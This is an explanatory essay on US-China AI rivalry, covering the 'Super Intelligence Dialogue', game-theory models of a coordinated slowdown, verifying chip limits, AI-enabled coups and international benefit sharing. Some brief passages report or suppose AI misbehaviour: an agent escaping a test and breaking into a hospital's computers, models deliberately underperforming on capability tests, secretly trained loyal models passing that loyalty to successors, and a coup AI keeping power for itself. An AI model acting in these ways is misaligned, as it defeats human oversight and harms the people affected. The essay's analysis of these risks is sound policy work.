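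The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's report still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter if negotiators ever try to limit superintelligence in the usual sense, since the American name now covers every kind of AI.

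The Trump-Xi summit produced no agreed limit on AI development. The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that experts criticised the lack of breakthroughs. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

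The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think that the US government had ordered an attack. A quick call could explain the accident and give Chinese engineers the information they need to stop the agent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But a government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was an accident, so the channel works best if the caller can offer evidence, such as records of what the AI did.

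Published accounts of the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November don't explain what they require of either country.

### Slowing down together

Some people inside the AI companies want to slow down by agreement. In a July 2026 open letter, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. By September, 1,386 employees had signed it. That month, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown to give safety research and public institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

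Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study whether companies could slow down without being forced to. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. As soon as the better company's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The result depends on λ, roughly the yearly chance of disaster if they race:

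- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slowdown.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain a slowdown, and racing at all times is no longer stable.

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 20%, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety research moves at half the top speed. The two limits are 5% and 10% a year. If safety research moved at 80% of the top speed, the limits would fall to 2% and 4%. Better safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain because companies that wait for it give up less progress.

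Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) develops a separate model in which countries either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Both models depend on the players recognising the danger. A president who calls the warnings a "hoax" will behave as if λ were close to zero.

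Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. If a company can hide its progress for L months, it can race for that long before its rival reacts, and it gains a lead of

L × (1 − g)

With safety research at half the top speed, seven months of hidden work would give the cheater a lead of three and a half months. At moderate levels of risk, a slowdown holds only if L is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, finds that when the danger is high, each company wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If neither can observe the other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

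This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about a rival could increase the danger. But the teams in their model make a single choice and can't respond to each other. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a cheater by racing, so each has a reason to keep its word. Without an agreement, governments might be safer not knowing exactly how close they are, but they need that knowledge to enforce one.

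### Could anyone check?

Governments could verify limits on hardware more easily than limits on research. Large data centres use so much power that satellites and electricity records can help find them. A few companies make nearly all the best chips, and inspectors could in principle track each chip from the factory to its final location.

Existing records are so poor that an American inspector could not rule out a hidden project in China by checking only the chips that appear in them. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 13 training runs of 100,000 chips each. The smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites and already in use, however, so China may have no way to bring them together secretly.

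Finding the chips also doesn't show how they are being used. The same chips can run a model for customers or train a stronger one. To tell which, inspectors would need to examine the software running on the chips or install monitoring devices that neither side could secretly alter.

How well a limit works also depends on what it restricts. A company could obey a limit on pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI has suggested, and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. A developer could also get around a limit on test scores by making a model do badly on purpose.

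Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on hardware. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 550 in five. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible with widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore work for several years but not for decades, unless it also slowed research on algorithms.

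Fudenberg and Koh recommend placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies, where they could see new models before release. This would shorten the time a company could cheat unnoticed. If evaluators reported monthly, the hidden lead in the earlier example would fall from three and a half months to two weeks.

Evaluators would also see the trade secrets that companies most want to protect. One way to limit the exposure is to publish conclusions without most of the confidential evidence behind them, as METR did after its work at Anthropic. Other American companies might accept a report like that because they know METR and could sue if Anthropic lied. The American and Chinese governments would have less reason to trust a summary by the other country's evaluator of evidence they couldn't see. They would need joint teams, or inspectors from a country that both trust, but neither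 government had announced plans for such teams or inspectors by early December 2026.

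## Would it be better for the first developer to be Western?

It would probably be better for a Western developer to be first if people can control the AI and if elections, courts and a free press continue to limit whoever runs it. Neither condition is certain. The answer also depends on where a person lives, since someone in Nairobi may care less about American civil liberties than about whether Kenyans will get to use the system.

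### The case for a democratic lead

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Police officers can look away, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and generals can change sides. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could end this dependence. Robots could police the streets, AI could judge every citizen's loyalty, and an automated army could obey one person perfectly. A dictatorship with these tools might never fall. Amodei explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a powerful AI could also read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

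This argument doesn't depend on Americans having better values. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts societies that can experiment and correct their errors. If the first developer's choices are going to last for generations, it matters a great deal that people can correct them.

Supporters also hope to use part of a democratic lead to make AI safer, which Aschenbrenner thinks would require a lead of about two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, estimates that tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend the American lead to 12–24 months. It adds that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

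The last part of the case is that smaller states might trust a coalition of allies more than a single superpower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

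American officials make the case more bluntly. Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest risk of AI was that China would get ahead, as Quaggin reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain. But he also said that whether AI creates a hero or a villain depends on how people use it, which leaves open the possibility of America becoming the villain.

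### What the argument assumes

For an American victory to be worth pursuing on these grounds, five things have to be true:

- The first developer gains power that lasts, or at least enough time to set rules that others have to accept.
- The developer can control its AI.
- Democratic limits on power survive once a government or company has such a system.
- The winner treats other countries better than its rival would have.
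- The effort to win doesn't make the AI much more dangerous.

A seven-month lead probably wouldn't bring lasting power, so the realistic choice may be between China matching an American AGI after six months and matching it after two years. The Chinese government would get AGI in both cases, and could use it against its own citizens.

Supporters of a democratic lead disagree about how to use it. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. That promise would leave the Communist Party free to build the permanent dictatorship he fears, at least inside China. Amodei is more ambitious. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes an earlier essay in which he wrote that democracies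 should set the terms for powerful AI partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. But a Chinese government that expected the winner to interfere in its affairs would have a much stronger reason to race.

### Could a few people seize power in a democracy?

An American victory would be much less attractive if a president, a general or a chief executive could use the AI to escape democratic control. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways this could become possible. A leader could order AI systems to be loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone, and that model might pass on this loyalty when it helped train its successors. Or a small group could have sole access to an AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, persuasion and planning.

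The events of December 2024 in South Korea show how much a democracy can depend on soldiers' reluctance to carry out orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

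AI soldiers might not hesitate. Suppose a plot needs the obedience of 50 unit commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If copies of one AI model command the units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of complete obedience is close to 90%. The calculation exaggerates the difference between AI and human officers, because human officers influence each other and a plotter would choose loyal ones. The developer could reduce the risk by training the model to refuse illegal orders. If it refused 99% of the time, the plot would have only a 1% chance of success. But the public would need some way to check the training, which is hard if the whole project is secret.

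Amodei shares much of this concern. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious danger, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies as the fourth, though he acknowledges that this is awkward to say as the head of one. He points out that American agencies can buy personal data from private firms and analyse it in bulk, and that recording every conversation in public places would probably be constitutional. He proposes closing the loophole for purchased data, banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing, and giving a court or legal panel the power to switch such weapons off. He also thinks that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed even the much less ambitious AI safety bills before it.

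American institutions are strong compared with China's but weaker than they used to be. In its 2025 report, Freedom House, a Washington organisation that has relied heavily on American government funding, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, down from 94 in 2010. China got nine. These scores measure how institutions perform under ordinary pressure, so they can't show whether courts could restrain a president who had the only superintelligence.

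The risk of a coup makes an American victory less attractive without making a Chinese one better. A Chinese leader would hardly need a coup, because the Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press.

A coup could also cause people to lose control of AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have other people oversee it while it did. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power.

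### Would a Chinese lead be as bad as its critics expect?

Critics of Amodei say he is too quick to infer from repression inside China that the country threatens everyone else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange that he uses Chinese surveillance to justify helping the United States develop weapons, when he accepts that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from it. A government can treat its own citizens brutally without wanting to conquer its neighbours. However, China has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and Anthropic points out that China has sold surveillance technology to other autocrats. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions.

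In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. This is a fair objection to alarm about a lead of a few months, but a weaker one to alarm about a lead of several years, which worries Amodei most.

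Some people expect China to share the wealth from AGI more equally, because its government has more power over companies and claims to be socialist, but the evidence is mixed. Xi Jinping has made "common prosperity" a slogan, but in a 2021 speech he warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people. Chinese citizens also couldn't vote him out if the gains went to the state, whereas American voters could replace a government that let a few shareholders keep everything, provided elections still mattered.

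The two countries' safety records also differ. According to Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a test by CAISI, a US government body, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test results show that DeepSeek's model was easier to misuse, but they are weak evidence about whether its developer could keep control of an AGI.

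American developers can't be confident of controlling their AI either, and if nobody can control a superintelligence, the nationality of the company that built it hardly matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that less severe incidents like the Hugging Face break-in have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over computers across the internet. Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape control while assuming that the United States would control the AI that made it dominant. Amadori and colleagues find the same assumption throughout the dominance doctrine.

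Another criticism is that preparing for a hostile China helps create one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essays help bring about the dangerous world they describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who concluded that governments failed to eliminate the great dangers of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of the security of humanity. The argument is plausible but hard to test. China's ambition to lead the world in AI dates from 2017 at the latest, seven years before the essays.

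### What Chinese officials and researchers want

China officially holds that no country should have a privileged place. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups based on ideology, a description that would fit Amodei's coalition of democracies. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese commerce ministry dismissed his plan as a Cold War script, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

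The principle of equal rights is convenient for a country that is behind, and China might interpret it differently if it took the lead. But Chinese officials could sincerely see a plan that slows everyone down and keeps China short of chips as a way to preserve American dominance.

Chinese specialists have been less hostile to the idea of slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes their response as scepticism rather than rejection, much like that in the United States. Scientists from both countries have also agreed on some limits. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in proposing "red lines" for all developers. One was that no AI should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

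A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, gave a more personal view in a blog post that spread widely in September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu thinks AI could lead either to communism, with much better living standards for everyone, or to a world like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else is left with weak AI. He expects the second outcome if Anthropic stays ahead forever, and wants the best AI to be open and cheap.

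Liu also says he has to keep working because other companies would build the same systems without him, a common argument for American participation in the race. He broke off his description of communism because he was afraid the censors would remove the post. His fear of American companies is reasonable, but his caution about the censors supports the American case for free speech.

### What countries on neither side want

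Governments outside the two leading countries tend to talk more about access than about who should win. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models applied to Indians too, even though India is a democracy, is wary of China and might therefore be expected to favour an American lead.

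Opinion polls show more trust in the United States than in China, but not much in either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The European Union is therefore the most trusted of the three but the least likely to build AGI first. However, the survey asked about regulation, and people may trust Europe to write good rules without wanting it to own the most powerful AI.

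Southeast Asia is more evenly divided. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore regularly asks officials, academics and business people in the region which power they would choose if they had to align with one. A slim majority chose China in 2024 (50.5%) and the United States in 2025 (52.3%). The question didn't mention AI, but the answers suggest that many well-informed people there don't think it would obviously be better for the United States to build AGI first.

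### How the preferred winner changes

People who disagree about the best winner may be answering different questions. Four of them matter: who holds the system, what checks bind the holder, whether the holder can control the system, and what outsiders receive. A simple model shows how the answers combine. Let c be the probability that the developer keeps control of its AI, and h the probability that checks on its power then hold. An outsider gets g if they hold and b if someone seizes unchecked power. Losing control of the AI is worth zero. The expected value of a victory to an outsider is

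V = c × [h × g + (1 − h) × b]

The developer's nationality doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only as a clue to the other answers.

Suppose that either country would have an 80% chance of keeping control, that checks would have an 80% chance of holding in the United States and a 30% chance in China, and that g is 1 and b is 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the rows below change them one at a time.

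| Assumption | Value of an American victory | Value of a Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| American checks are as weak as Chinese ones | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Either developer has only a 10% chance of keeping control | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Haste halves the American chance of keeping control | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| The United States shares little (g = 0.4) and China shares fully | 0.29 | 0.35 |

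An American victory is clearly better with the starting numbers. If control is unlikely, an American victory is still twice as good, but both outcomes are so poor that improving control matters far more than who wins. If the United States shares little, an outsider should prefer a Chinese victory, while an American who receives the full benefits still values an American victory at 0.67. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about the two governments but prefer different winners.

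The row about haste most closely matches the dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics. Aschenbrenner would object that Chinese developers would hurry too. If haste also halved China's chance of keeping control, a Chinese victory would be worth only 0.18, and an American victory would again be better.

But a government can only change the odds of who wins. Suppose that racing harder raises the chance of an American victory from 70% to 90%, but lowers the chance that either country keeps control from 80% to 70%. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the expected value to an outsider falls from 0.58 to 0.56. Racing would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of control by less than eight percentage points.

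## Can the benefits be shared without giving up the lead?

A leading country could share the income from AGI, and many of the goods it makes possible, without helping its rivals catch up. Letting foreigners use the system would be riskier, and giving them its weights or training methods could erase most of the country's lead. It would be harder to convince other countries that the sharing would last, because a country with AGI might stop once it no longer needed anyone's help. Most of the programmes that existed in 2026 sold technology to other countries, and none would have solved this problem.

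### What could be shared

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI, or to the income or goods it produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups the options by whether the leader shares money, access to AI systems or the resources for building them. The table breaks these groups down, from least to most sensitive.

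| What the leader shares | What the receiver gains | Security cost to the leader | Leader's bargaining power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Money for any purpose | Very low, unless the money pays for a rival project | Can threaten to stop later payments |
| Finished goods, such as medicines | Better health or cheaper products | Low | Can withhold new goods |
| Use of a model | The AI's work, without the cost of training it | Moderate, because of misuse and distillation | Grows, because the leader can cut off access at once |
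| Compute | The means to run and train its own models | High if the chips reach a rival | Can refuse more chips, but can't easily recover old ones |
| Weights | A model it can run and change without permission | Very high, because users can remove the safeguards | Mostly lost, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Methods | The ability to build later models, given enough compute | Very high, and longer-lasting than for weights | Lost for good |

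Money is the most flexible benefit to share. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, so they could use cash but not a free AI tutor. AI can also be too expensive for people who are online. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, at least 21% of the average income in a low-income country.

Dennis and colleagues find three main motives for sharing benefits, which lead to different choices. People who want poor countries to grow faster may prefer cash or cheap access. Governments that fear dependence on foreign technology want chips, training and model weights. A leading country that wants allies and customers has most to gain from selling access, because it can threaten to withdraw that access.

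Sharing could also make the race safer or more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a margin of 0.2 over its rival and enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. If a share of the income halved enmity by making losing less painful, the level would rise to 0.8. But if the leader shared chips and methods, and this halved its margin as well as enmity, the level would be 0.4 again. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that sharing technology could draw a trailing country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

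### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extreme. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests rates that rise in bands, like an income tax. The bands depend on the company's profits as a share of world output, so inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger large payments.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and an AI company makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year. At the suggested rates, it would owe:

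| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $3,000 billion | $370.8 billion |

The company would give away about 12% of its profit. Split among the nearly 700 million people who, by Dennis and colleagues' figure, were then living in extreme poverty, the money would come to about $530 each. The company would still keep at least half of every extra dollar it earned, so it would have reason to keep growing.

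A company can make this promise cheaply only while a windfall seems unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, and estimated the promise's expected cost at less than $1 billion in present value. If a company instead saw a 20% chance of earning $3 trillion a year, starting in five years, the same promise would have an expected cost of about $460 billion at a discount rate of 10% a year.

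The legal argument has the same weakness. American courts usually let directors give company money to charity if they can reasonably expect the company to benefit, for example through a better reputation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should assess a promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. That defence is strong if the company seemed unlikely ever to have to pay, but much weaker if it expected to build AGI soon.

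A Windfall Clause can send money abroad without waiting for a legislature, whereas a tax on the profits would mainly benefit the country that collects it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the clause could also make racing less attractive, since companies would gain less from winning.

OpenAI once had a similar rule. It capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it needed investors and the cap put them off. The non-profit had not yet received any money under the rule. It was given about 26% of the company's shares instead, with a right to more if the share price rose enough. It now gains from ordinary success as well, but would get a much smaller part of an extreme windfall.

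### Owning a share of the first AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people everywhere own part of the company that builds AGI. Foreign governments, pension funds and private citizens would buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. The company might reserve the shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. The host government would still regulate the company, but would promise not to seize it or tax away its profits.

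This would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company's independence. It also needs no new international institution, since stock markets and company law already exist. Bostrom points out that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States.

The main weakness is that people need money to buy shares. Norway's state investment fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If it owned the same percentage of the company in the example, its part of the $3 trillion annual profit would be $45 billion, or about $8,000 for each Norwegian. A Kenyan farmer with no savings would get nothing unless a government or charity bought shares on her behalf.

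Bostrom compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for his model, share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. His model is therefore more equal by this measure, but most of the gap comes from including wealthy people outside the United States, and it would barely affect the poorest half of the world.

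Shares also wouldn't protect a rival from an AGI's military uses. Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own project, though perhaps with less urgency.

### What countries and companies offered in 2026

American programmes mostly help companies sell AI. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to export American AI, each with a package that covers everything from hardware to applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that US diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". Buyers get faster export reviews and help finding federal finance. The government had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

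The largest recent deal went to one of the world's richest countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, about one for every ten residents. American companies will operate 200,000 in their own data centres there, and Qatar's national AI company will get the other 100,000. Qatar must control access to the chips and check who uses them. The United States therefore keeps considerable control over compute it has nominally shared.

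*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The Qatari deal may serve both purposes, but it does little for countries that can't pay. Aid for those countries has been much smaller. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership to spend $100 million on AI access and training in developing countries, enough to buy only a few thousand advanced chips.

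China has made broader offers but has published few funding figures. In its 2023 governance initiative, it promised to help poorer countries with AI products and infrastructure. In a 2024 action plan, it added a commitment to run ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese open-weight models have probably done more for foreign users than any of these plans, though companies release them for their own reasons.

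The United Nations has concentrated on giving countries a voice. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it. This matters because 118 countries had joined none of the seven major international AI initiatives that a UN advisory body examined. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills and computing capacity in developing countries. The fund would equal less than 0.5% of what four American companies planned to spend that year.

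Some company pledges are larger. In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks, but it didn't reserve the money for poor countries. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital investment in Kenya, including a laboratory to support local AI developers. Kenya could benefit a great deal from the project, but the companies would own much of what they built.

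### Atoms for Peace

The United States has before offered to share a dangerous technology in return for limits on its use. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in a speech to the United Nations. Under the plan, the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and research if they promised not to use that help to build weapons. In 1954, Congress relaxed its 1946 ban on sharing nuclear secrets, and in 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency began work to promote peaceful uses and inspect them.

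The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, and some of the knowledge later helped weapons programs. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test peaceful. The original agreements had not required international inspections of the reactor.

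The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. This may be partly because governments that already wanted weapons sought civilian help. But the Indian case shows that training and equipment can outlast the promises that came with them.

The bargain also had some success. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Only nine have it today, though American security guarantees and the cost of weapons also discouraged others. Many countries resent that the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals.

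A country can sell the use of an AI model without sharing its weights, much as it can sell electricity to a neighbor without handing over the reactor. Sharing the weights is riskier than handing over a reactor, because inspectors can visit a reactor and weigh its fuel, while a country could copy a model's weights in secret and remove the safeguards.

### Why would the leader keep its promise?

A leader that cares only about its own interests will share as long as stopping would cost it more than sharing. Suppose it has promised to share at a cost of $370 billion a year, and other countries could cost it $1 trillion a year by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. It would keep its promise. If AGI then helped it build its own factories, and the threatened loss fell to $100 billion, it would save $270 billion a year by breaking the promise. The leader could therefore sign an agreement sincerely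 and still have a strong reason to abandon it later.

Rich countries often miss even modest aid targets. In 2023 only five of 31 exceeded the United Nations' goal of giving 0.7% of national income. Terms of access to AI can also change quickly. The June 2026 order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models without notice. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatened import restrictions against any country that tolerated evasion of the new chip rules. Whatever the security reasons for these measures, a government that had built its health service on American AI would have had little say in them.

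Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise can leave a country worse off than if it had never received help, because it may have stopped developing its own alternatives. A leading country could also threaten to withdraw its help unless others gave it votes at the United Nations, military bases or trade concessions.

Bostrom suggests several ways to bind the host country. It could sign treaties, let the company keep data centres and copies of the weights abroad, or give other countries a shared power to switch off the chips. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key and regularly send a signal to the company's data centres, which would run only if at least four signals arrived. Any six countries could then stop the data centres by withholding their signals, but no smaller group could.

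Each of these measures has a weakness. A superpower can leave a treaty, and weights stored abroad are easier for others to steal. The host country could copy the weights to machines without the switch, perhaps with the AGI's help. The switch would work best early on, while the host still needed those data centres. American officials would be unlikely to accept the switch at all.

Transferring something valuable before AGI arrives is safer than promising to share later. A fund that already owns shares, or holds cash in several countries, doesn't depend on the leader's future generosity, although the leader could still cancel the shares. Early transfers matter most for poor countries, because they have the least power to enforce a promise. China could threaten retaliation, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines for as long as the leader needed them. Kenya could do neither, so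 it would do better to ask for a stake now than to rely on payments later.
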